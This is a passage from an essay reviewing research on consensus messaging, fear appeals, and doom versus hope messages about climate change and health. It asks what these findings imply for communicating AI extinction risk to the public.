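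Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the model predicts a small effect on support for policy, because a statement about what scientists have concluded doesn't recommend a policy. This is a reasonable defence of the psychology, but it doesn't help campaigners who need to increase that support. The model also leaves out response efficacy, the belief that an action would work. A worried person might not support a carbon tax if they doubt it would reduce warming.

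### Two messages in 27 countries

Most of the earlier experiments took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) extended the evidence to 10,527 adults on six continents. The researchers recruited them in July and August 2023, mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the samples don't represent whole countries. About 68% of participants had a university degree. The national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany.

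Participants thought they were giving opinions on a randomly chosen news topic, and each read one of three statements. One group read the classic message that "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". A second group read an updated message, which added that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, which gave them the same number but no information about the climate. Everyone then read about an upcoming science fiction film as a distraction before answering the main questions.

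Before the messages, participants estimated on average that 84.9% of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and 72% of participants guessed too low. They estimated on average that 83.9% of scientists see a crisis, which was close to the true figure.

The table compares the results with those of the 2019 American experiment. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would put about 68% of the message group above the control group's average, and an effect of 0.05 would put about 52% above it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

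| Outcome | United States, as published | United States, rescaled | 27 countries, classic message | 27 countries, updated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement that human-caused climate change is happening | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that it is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
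| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The American researchers divided each effect by the spread in how much people changed their answers. People's changes vary less than their answers do, so this gives larger numbers. The rescaled column divides the same effects by the spread of the answers, which makes them more comparable with the 27-country results and removes most of the apparent difference between the experiments. The remaining gap in perceived agreement makes sense, since the Americans in the 2019 experiment started with an average estimate of 67% and had more to correct.

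The international test didn't find a direct effect on support for public action, but its evidence against one is weak. The data were about 1.6 times as likely if the classic message had no effect as if it raised support. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.08, which includes the rescaled American estimate of 0.05. A single message may raise support very slightly or not at all. Even if the effect is real, it is only on whether people say "society" should do more, in answer to a question that mentions neither a specific policy nor the government.

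The updated message raised perceived scientific agreement that climate change is a crisis by 0.23 standard deviations, but it did not increase belief in a crisis, worry or support more than the classic message did. One explanation is that participants already knew roughly how many scientists see a crisis. The researchers also suggest that 88% agreement may be too low to persuade people, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message. If so, a consensus message about AI risk would be even less likely to persuade people, because AI researchers agree much less.

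Neither message seems to have backfired among sceptics. People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their estimates started lower. Among people who started from the same estimate, those on the left were likely to move more than those on the right. The messages may therefore narrow the gap between groups even if conservatives find them less convincing.

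A participant who has just read "97%" can also repeat the number without believing it, or give the answer she thinks the researchers want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint about this concern, concludes that consensus messages correct misperceptions. Researchers have also begun to test the messages outside online surveys. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script to American residents in short doorstep conversations. The title reports a change in beliefs, but the sample of 158 is far too small to detect an effect on support as small as those in the table.

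### What agreement tells people about the scientists

A consensus message also gives people evidence about the scientists themselves. If nearly all of them agree, they may be skilled and have found the truth, or they may be biased and would have said the same thing whatever the evidence. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how 2,545 Americans chose between these explanations.

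Learning that scientists agree can raise a listener's trust in them and her suspicion that they are biased at the same time. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that climate science is skilled and honest, a 20% chance that it is biased, and a 30% chance that it is muddled. She gives a skilled field and a biased one each a 40% chance of reaching 97% agreement, and a muddled one only a 5% chance. When she learns that 97% of climate scientists agree, Bayes' rule raises her probability that the field is skilled and honest from 50% to 68% and that it is biased from 20% to 27%, and lowers her probability that it is muddled from 30% to 5%.

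Real participants reasoned similarly on average. Orchinik and colleagues asked them to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed, and to rate their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias at each level. In the control group of 847 people, each additional percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Changes in what people thought of the scientists, especially their skill, accounted for about 45% of the total effect on belief. This share is uncertain, because it was 40% in a second sample and 9% in a third.

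Some participants moved in the opposite direction from the average. When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced that humans cause climate change. Some may have found near-unanimity suspicious, but the change was small and the scales were fine-grained, so people who saw no real difference could have lowered their answers by accident. Even when agreement rose from 50% to 75%, 42% of people lowered their answers. Across the whole range, 26% of participants became less convinced on average as agreement increased, which is a better sign of genuine distrust.

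Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised belief by a further 2.4 points and improved participants' opinion of the skill of scientists who accept human-caused climate change. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had little effect on how biased participants thought the scientists were. People who suspect that scientists are biased may need more than an assurance from institutions they distrust.

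### Making settled science look disputed

Opponents of climate policy knew that apparent disagreement among scientists helped them before psychologists modeled its effects. In 2002 the American political strategist Frank Luntz advised his readers to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate", because he expected the public to change its mind once it thought the science was settled. Groups that stand to gain from delaying climate policy have spent decades spreading doubt about human-caused climate change.

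A well-known example is the debunked Oregon petition, which claims that 31,487 American scientists, 9,029 of them with PhDs, reject human-caused climate change. The count is large enough to impress people, but it doesn't show what share of scientists signed or how many signers study the climate.

In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which Americans saw a website presenting this petition. In the first, all 207 participants had seen a consensus message a week earlier. Those who then saw the petition put scientific agreement at 82.7%, compared with 89.6% in the group that didn't. Their support for action was also lower, but not significantly. In the second experiment, which had 755 participants and a control group that read nothing about the climate, the petition significantly lowered both perceived agreement, from 72.4% to 63.1%,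 and support for action, from 5.44 to 5.24 on a seven-point scale.

The petition lowered support by 0.20 points, more than twice the 0.08 points that the consensus message added in the 2019 experiment. This suggests that discouraging people may be easier than winning them over, but the two studies used different samples. The petition also denied human-caused climate change outright, in addition to misreporting scientific opinion, and that denial could reduce support even among people who ignored the number of signatures. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, van der Linden acknowledges that misinformation works less predictably than consensus messages do.

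Journalists can create a similar impression without meaning to deceive. If a news programme invites one climate scientist and one sceptic to debate, each gets half the time, although the sceptic speaks for about 3% of the field. This is called false balance. Kerr and Wilson's *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) cites experiments in which people thought scientists agreed less after reading falsely balanced reports or claims from sceptic organisations, or after watching a video about a climate conspiracy.

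Even modest disagreement among scientists can reduce public support for policy. Logemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people who learned that 80% of scientists agreed supported environmental policies significantly less than people who learned that 98% did. Logemann and colleagues also cite research in which misinformation about climate change made people less likely to sign petitions to stop global warming. Signing a petition is a small political action, so this finding is closer to a measure of political behavior than the survey answers in the consensus experiments are.

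### What an honest message about AI could say

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) recommends highlighting a scientific consensus when one exists. AI experts haven't reached one on the size of extinction risk. Climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, whereas surveys of AI researchers produce a range of probabilities, and communicators can choose which threshold to report. Citing the latest AI Impacts survey, a campaigner could truthfully say that most researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, while a company could say that about three quarters of them put the chance below 25%.

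An honest message would do better to report agreement on a narrower claim. For example, 77% of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and a majority in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research. Such claims don't falsely suggest that experts agree on a number, but they are weaker, because an expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both endorse them.

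The effect of such a message would depend on what people already assume. The climate messages worked because most participants had guessed too low. Learning that 77% of experts worry about AI catastrophe would probably raise concern among people who think only a few eccentrics do. People who assume that nearly every expert worries would learn that almost a quarter don't, and might become less concerned. A campaign would therefore need to find out what the public thinks AI experts believe before publishing the correct figure.

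A campaign would also need to decide who the experts are. Field accepted anyone with graduate-level coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience in it, a much looser standard than publishing research on catastrophic risk. A reply in the forum thread *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argues that AI risk isn't an established field like climate science, and that technical researchers are trained to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast where AI as a whole is heading. A campaign could find more agreement by surveying safety researchers instead, but critics would object that people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose that career.

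Another obstacle is that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts, according to ScienceBlog. If Orchinik and colleagues are right that consensus messages work partly because people find the scientists credible, people will probably give less weight to agreement among AI scientists than among climate scientists.

False balance applies somewhat differently to AI, because researchers really are divided. Giving equal time to a worried AI researcher and an unworried one needn't mislead anyone. But a programme that pairs Yampolskiy with someone who dismisses the risk entirely leaves out the many researchers in between, and viewers could conclude that they must choose between certain doom and no danger.

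### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

Researchers have tested consensus messages about AI, but these messages made a hopeful claim. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these links, the messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

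The effects varied with collective scientific efficacy, or how well people think scientists can work together. Beliefs played a larger part among people who rated this ability low, and hope played a larger part among those who rated it high. This differs from collective efficacy among citizens, since a person can think scientists work together very well and still think that voters like her have no influence over AI companies.

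We can't infer from these results how people would respond to a consensus message about extinction. The experiments measured support for more AI research and a stated willingness to tell others, and neither is political action to reduce a danger. The effects were also indirect, so the doubts about the later steps in the climate results apply here too. An extinction warning would work mainly through worry rather than hope, and someone who became more worried might well want less AI research, except research on safety.

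## Health warnings: fear with and without a remedy

A consensus message about climate change tells people what scientists think but doesn't ask them to do anything. Health campaigns usually do both, for example by warning smokers about lung cancer and urging them to quit. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour, and they have run experiments on such messages since the 1950s. Many of these experiments include a warning with no remedy, which is how most people hear an estimate of AI extinction risk.

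### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Early theorists thought of fear as a drive that pushes people to act. They expected moderate fear to persuade best, because too much would make people turn away. Researchers abandoned this theory in the 1970s for lack of evidence. In 1970, Howard Leventhal proposed that people respond to a danger and to their fear of it in two separate processes, but he didn't explain what determines which one dominates. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation, which she called the extended parallel process model.

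In the model, a person first judges the threat by asking how serious the harm is (severity) and whether it could happen to her (susceptibility). If the harm seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message and never considers the remedy. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes frightened and then judges efficacy by asking whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy).

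If she answers yes to both, she tries to reduce the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. Witte calls this danger control. If she doubts either, trying to control the danger seems pointless, so she tries to get rid of the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, gives examples. One person decides that he won't get skin cancer (denial), another finds the subject too frightening and stops thinking about it (avoidance), and a third ignores the message because he resents the attempt to persuade him (reactance).

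Witte distinguishes perceived threat, a judgement, from fear, an emotion. She argues that judgements of threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear leads them to reject it. Helplessness corresponds to judging efficacy to be low. Avoidance and some kinds of disbelief are ways of coping with the fear that remains.

A warning without a remedy doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. According to Allen and Witte, people given no information about efficacy rely on their past experience and existing beliefs. For example, a driver who sees a film of a car crash already knows how to fasten a seat belt.

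### One leaflet, three smokers

Witte also proposed a diagnostic score, which subtracts a person's perceived threat from their perceived efficacy. A positive score predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. Suppose three smokers read the same leaflet, which warns about lung disease and advises them to quit. They rate each of the four judgements from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented.

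| Reader | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 − 8 = +2 | Tries to quit |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Avoids the subject |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 − 4 = +6 | Ignores the leaflet |

Anna and Ben see the same threat, and both think quitting works. But Ben has tried to quit four times and no longer believes he can, so the model predicts that he will throw the leaflet away and change the channel when an anti-smoking advertisement comes on. Carla smokes only at parties and doesn't think the warning applies to her. She has the highest score of the three but does nothing, so the score is useful only for people who already take the threat seriously.

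A more frightening message could also make things worse by lowering a reader's score. A fourth reader, David, rates the threat at 6 out of 10 and efficacy at 7, for a score of +1. The publisher then adds photographs of diseased lungs, and David's threat rating rises to 9. His score falls to −2, and the model now predicts avoidance. If the publisher also prints a free helpline number, and this raises David's self-efficacy from 2 to 5, his score returns to +1.

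The subtraction treats one point of efficacy as cancelling one point of threat, which is convenient but arbitrary. In the model itself, threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects. Both versions imply that the effect of fear depends on efficacy, and experiments can test this.

### The average effect of a frightening message

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. The table gives the average effects of fear appeals in standard deviations. The correlations in the first row (0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour) have been converted to standard deviations so that they can be compared with the other rows.

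| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte, first published in 2000 | More than 100 articles | Attitudes / intentions / behaviour | 0.28 / 0.22 / 0.30 |
| Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear* | 248 samples, 27,372 people | All three combined | 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 |

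An effect of 0.29 would put about 61% of the people who saw the more frightening message above the comparison group's average. This is a modest but useful result for a leaflet or short film. The close agreement between the last two rows is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and they share many experiments.

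Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found almost no difference in effect (−0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). A campaigner who has already made people take a danger seriously may therefore gain nothing by frightening them more, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

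### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Popular accounts of Witte's model often warn against frightening people without offering a remedy. *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a web page by the American research and training organisation ORAU, says that fear appeals which "don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire". "Backfire" could mean that such messages sometimes make people act less safely than they would have without any warning, or only that they make some people defensive.

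Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals without an efficacy statement have a negative effect on average, or merely work less well than fear appeals with one. The average effect was 0.43 with an efficacy statement and 0.21 without (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29), so fear appeals without one worked about half as well but didn't backfire on average.

Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that left out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it, for example by telling people they could catch HIV even while using a condom. In 17 comparisons, messages that questioned whether the remedy worked still had a positive average effect of 0.23. In 10 comparisons, messages that described the remedy as difficult had an effect of 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero. Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about these results because few researchers have tested such messages.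 They also suspect that experimenters may write frightening messages more persuasively in other ways, which would make fear look more effective than it is.

The averages combine very different results from individual experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues list separate effects of fear for messages with low and high efficacy. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella on smoking, with about 280 people in each comparison, fear had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Smalec and Klingle, who studied bulimia, found that fear made people less likely to seek help when the message described seeking help as difficult (−0.60), but much more likely when the message described it as easy (1.40). The negative effect looks like a real backfire, but each comparison included only 22 people. An experiment by Wurtele and Maddux on exercise found the largest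 effect of fear (1.42) in the comparison with no efficacy message.

The popular claim has some basis in the evidence on defensive reactions. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals produced more denial, avoidance and reactance. The correlation was 0.20, larger than any they found between fear appeals and attitudes, intentions or behaviour. People who reacted defensively were also less likely to follow the advice. A warning can therefore increase both action and avoidance if it moves some previously indifferent people to act and others to stop listening. A campaign that counts only the people who act would miss those who stopped listening, who may be harder to reach next time.

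### The objection that few experiments test the model

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think the large meta-analyses don't test Witte's model properly. A proper test needs four groups, which get either a mild or a frightening warning, with or without a remedy. It also has to measure what people do, not only what they intend.

The four groups are necessary because a frightening message with a remedy can work best whether or not fear works without one. Suppose 10% of people act after a mild warning without a remedy. In one pattern, making the warning frightening adds 5 percentage points and including a remedy adds another 5, so 15% act with either change and 20% act with both. In another pattern, neither change has any effect alone, but 20% act with both.

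Allen and Witte found that threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive, with no significant interaction between them. But in *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six studies that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (an effect of 0.71). Peters and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier research to flawed methods.

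Bigsby and Albarracín partly answer this objection. They counted intentions as well as behaviour, which gave them 19 comparisons (2,166 people) from experiments that varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who received the frightening message, adding efficacy information had an effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters, Ruiter and Kok found. Both sides therefore agree that a frightened audience benefits from hearing about a remedy. But Bigsby and Albarracín left out the people who received mild messages, so this analysis can't show whether fear has any effect when efficacy is low.

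The best evidence that fear can work without a stated remedy is the effect size of 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without an efficacy statement. This figure also comes from randomised experiments, each of which compared a more frightening message with a milder one or with no message. However, people who hear no efficacy statement may still feel capable of acting. Most already know how to brush their teeth or fasten a seat belt, and fear can work by reminding them. The six studies may have found no effect of threat under low efficacy because more of their participants doubted the remedy. If so, the two results are compatible, and the 0.21 is weak evidence about people who have no idea what to do.

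Whether intentions should count is a separate dispute. Both of the later meta-analyses cite research by Daniel O'Keefe, who found that the same kinds of message are more persuasive whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This justifies using intentions to find the better of two messages, but not to predict how many people will act. Intentions can be particularly misleading about vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got vaccinated when a fear appeal was added to a flipchart about tetanus.

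### Which kind of efficacy matters

In Witte's model, the two kinds of efficacy are equally necessary, but Bigsby and Albarracín found that only response efficacy helped. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they explained that the remedy works and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it does. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made almost no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without).

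Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one of the 84 manuscripts analysed, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy information independently of response efficacy information. A sentence telling smokers they can quit may also do little to change a belief based on years of failed attempts. Allen and Witte had found that self-efficacy information helped about as much as response efficacy information. The safest conclusion is that a warning should explain why the remedy works, and that a few encouraging words about the reader's abilities may not add much.

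### When the remedy is a law or a treaty

Anna can quit smoking on her own, but nobody can pass a law or sign a treaty alone. A nurse who fears AI extinction may be confident that she can call her senator, but her call alone wouldn't reduce the danger. Many other people would have to call too, Congress would have to respond, and the law would have to work. So collective and political efficacy matter more here than self-efficacy.

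We can use invented figures to compare the nurse with someone considering a vaccine. He is 95% sure that he can get to the clinic and thinks the vaccine has a 90% chance of protecting him, so he gives his plan a 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, chance of working. The nurse is also 95% sure that she can make her call. But she sees a 30% chance that enough other people will campaign, a 20% chance that Congress would then pass a law, and a 50% chance that the law would prevent the catastrophe. Her plan's chance of working is therefore 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50, or just under 3%.

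Training the nurse to speak to politicians might raise the first figure from 95% to 100%, which would leave the total at 3%. If she saw a large campaign forming and doubled her estimate of the chance that enough people would join, the total would double to nearly 6%. Evidence that other people are taking part may therefore matter more to her than instructions. Her own call also adds much less than 3 percentage points, since it probably wouldn't change whether the campaign succeeds. She might still call because the stakes are so high or because she thinks it is her duty, but Witte's model leaves out both reasons.

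Response efficacy is also harder to establish. A doctor can cite trials of a vaccine, but nobody has tested a treaty on superintelligent AI, and researchers disagree even on whether AI development should speed up or slow down. Bigsby and Albarracín advise communicators to always include information that the remedy works. An honest campaigner for an AI treaty can explain how it might work and point to treaties on other dangers, but can't promise that it would succeed.

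Fear control may also be more tempting when the danger is shared. Ben is more likely to become ill if he persuades himself that smoking is harmless. The nurse can persuade herself that AI is harmless and feel better, while her own risk of dying hardly changes, because one citizen has so little influence over the outcome. But if millions of people did the same, the law would fail for lack of support.

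Few fear-appeal experiments test any of this, though climate researchers have since studied hope and collective efficacy more directly. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. The 11 comparisons about the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues put the figure for this category at 0.24. A 1965 experiment by Powell, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, compared threats to the listener, his family and the nation. Attitudes moved strongly towards the message when the family was in danger (0.84) but barely moved when the nation was (0.01). Each comparison had only 24 to 28 men, too few to show whether people respond less to a threat that everyone shares.

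Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better when they recommend a one-time action (0.43) than a repeated one (0.21). A campaign about AI might therefore be more effective if it asked for one letter or one signature. But passing a law usually takes years of pressure, and a frightened person who has signed a petition may feel calm enough to stop there.

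## Climate change: messages of doom and messages of hope

People who worry about climate change, like people who fear AI, can't remove the danger on their own. Some campaigners describe catastrophe because they think people underestimate the danger, while others fear that such talk makes people give up. Experiments can measure the effect of a single message over the next 15 minutes fairly well, but they measure the effect of years of such messages much less reliably.

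### Early evidence against doom

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) makes a widely cited case against frightening people. It reports one study of pictures of climate change and another of icons, such as polar bears, that stand for the whole problem. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally did little to make them feel personally involved.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed a reason why such messages might fail. Many people believe that the world is fair and orderly, and a disaster that harms innocent children contradicts that belief. They can protect the belief by denying or discounting the disaster, which also makes them less willing to do anything about it.

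In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire*, 97 Berkeley undergraduates reported how sceptical they were about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world. They then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Among strong believers in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the ending with solutions reduced it. Weak believers did not show this pattern.

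Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". This primed them to think of the world as either just or unjust before they answered questions about climate change. The results again supported the theory.

These samples are very small. An experiment that splits 45 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of a fear appeal in health research. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues called Feinberg and Willer's original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many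 as in the two originals combined.

Evidence for the opposite view has also proved fragile. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues found that threatening and humorous climate messages both raised people's intention to engage in activism, and that the threatening message also made the risk seem greater. They later repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*). None of these effects reappeared, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In the repeat experiment, the humorous message made the risk seem greater, but only to participants under 22.

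### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages on the same outcomes in a much larger experiment. It analysed 59,440 people from 63 countries, each randomly assigned to one of the messages or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Each group had roughly 5,000 people.

People who received the doom message first rated how hopeful, scared, angry, helpless and guilty they felt about climate change. They then saw pictures and read that warming was happening faster and would do more damage than scientists had thought. They also read that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface". Afterwards they rated their emotions again.

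Among the other ten, the closest to a message of hope described protests that had changed policy and the international effort to restore the ozone layer. Two messages asked people to write letters, one to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055 and one from their own future selves in 2030. Another described recent disasters in the reader's region to make the danger feel closer. Two appealed to patriotism and one invited people to work together. The remaining three told people that 99% of climate scientists agree, that many of their fellow citizens see an emergency, or that more and more people are taking action.

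Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes. In the most demanding, people could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a person completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. The task was tedious, so it tested whether people would make an effort for the climate and not just agree with statements about it.

| Outcome | Measure | Most effective message | Effect of the doom message |
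|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements about climate change, rated 0–100 | Making the danger feel close (up 2.3 points) | A slight rise at most |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated 0–100 | Letter to a child (up 2.6 points) | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about diet and emissions | The doom message | Up 12.1% |
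| Tree planting | Pages completed, 0–8 | None did better than the control text | Fewer pages |

Of the 11 strategies, the doom message therefore increased sharing the most, but it reduced the number of trees planted, so a campaigner's verdict on it would depend on which outcome they counted. Posting is easy, and alarmed people may want to pass something on. Neither outcome is political action, so the experiment doesn't show whether doom messages make people write to their representatives.

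Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have made individual effort seem futile, which would be a form of helplessness. The evidence for this is weak. The letter to a child and the invitation to work together also reduced tree planting, and neither is gloomy. All the messages that reduced it took a long time to complete, and the tree-planting task came last in a survey that people expected to take 15 minutes. Some participants may have run out of patience.

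When the researchers adjusted for time spent on the messages, five messages increased tree planting, but the doom message did not, and some messages still reduced it. This analysis was exploratory and can't fully separate a message's effect from differences between readers, because people who spend longer on a text may also be more willing to search for numbers. About half of all participants completed the maximum of eight pages, which made increases harder to detect.

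In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the results for the American participants. The academics more accurately predicted the effects on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to distrust anyone, including an expert, who is sure that messages of doom stop people from acting or push them to act.

### Disasters that people can prevent

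A frightening future may motivate people more if they think they can still prevent it. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. In four of the exercises, people imagined and wrote about either a bad future that could follow from failing to address climate change or a good one that could follow from action. The events happened either to them or to a fictional character. Each of these four exercises had about 375 participants.

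People's intentions to act rose most when they imagined themselves in the bad future. Their intentions also rose when they imagined the character there, but not when they imagined either themselves or the character in the good future. The actions included personal ones, such as driving less, and collective ones, such as volunteering and contacting representatives. However, Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions.

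The most effective exercise increased anger, fear and perceived risk, but not the impact that people thought climate actions would have. Information about how much various actions reduce emissions did increase perceived impact, but it didn't raise intentions to act. This is some evidence against the view that a frightened audience mainly needs to hear that the remedy works. It may be because the survey asked how much an action would help if many people did it, and someone can be certain that it would help but doubt that many people will do it.

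*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (2025) describes a choose-your-own-story climate game that seems to have had the opposite effect. Every path ended badly, and playing the game reduced people's support for climate policies and their action on climate change. The researchers suspect that it made players feel hopeless, but they didn't test this. They suggest trying a version in which the player can change the course of history. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but both fit the idea that fear is more useful when people's choices still matter.

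Studies of people's ordinary moods give weaker evidence. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (2026) found that people in a British sample who felt more fear supported climate policy more, but it found no such link for dread. None of the ten emotions in the study predicted climate action. The study found only correlations, although its title suggests cause and effect.

### Showing people that they can succeed together

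*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured political action more directly, testing 17 messages on 31,324 US residents. The message with the most consistent effects tried to raise collective efficacy. It described how the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, had helped advance climate policies in the Inflation Reduction Act, partly by urging people to contact officials. It also told readers that taking part would make them happier and connect them with others.

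This message raised a score for public advocacy by 10 points out of 100. Public advocacy included actions such as joining a mailing list or promising to attend a march. The message also raised a score for political advocacy by 6 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 8). That score combined signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians. Follow-up analyses suggest that the message worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that action can be effective, although its emotional part also mattered.

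The letters are the best evidence in the experiment, because participants actually wrote them and the researchers delivered them. In the control group, 41% wrote one. A patriotic appeal to protect the American way of life increased letter writing the most, raising the odds by 27%, which is equivalent to an increase from 41% to about 47% of participants. A message that paired frightening consequences with solutions, as health research recommends, was not the most effective on any of the main outcomes.

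These percentages would be much lower outside a survey, because participants had already agreed to take part and had the letter in front of them. Most of the messages also had limited effects on Republicans. Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later, but only 25% replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

### Could reassurance make people relax?

A hopeful message may persuade people that others are already solving the problem. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported, in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, that news of progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to do more. Sinclair and colleagues found that imagining good futures didn't raise people's intentions to act, though this doesn't show that it lowered them.

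The evidence in favor of hopeful messages is about equally direct. Stories of successful campaigns increased advocacy among Americans. In the 63-country experiment, the message about effective collective action increased policy support, except among people who doubted climate change.

The results are easier to reconcile if hope can affect both how large the remaining danger seems and how much people think they can do about it. As an invented example, suppose a woman's motivation is her rating of the danger multiplied by the chance she gives a campaign of reducing it, much as threat and efficacy multiply in Witte's model of fear. She rates the danger at 8 out of 10 and the chance at 20%, which gives 1.6. News that emissions are already falling lowers her danger rating to 5 and her motivation to 1.0. A story about campaigners who won a new law lowers the danger rating only to 7 but raises the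 chance to 40%, so her motivation rises to 2.8. Telling people that things are improving could therefore have the opposite effect to telling them that people like them made things improve.

Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, based on surveys of Americans. Constructive hope comes from seeing people act and believing that they can solve the problem, while false hope is the expectation that God or nature will solve it. Constructive doubt is doubt that people will do enough, while fatalistic doubt is the belief that humans can't affect the outcome. Constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with more support for policy and more willingness to act politically, and the other two were associated with less. The surveys can't show whether the beliefs or the political attitudes came first, but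 they suggest that people can doubt others will do enough without believing that action is useless.

### Believing that it is too late

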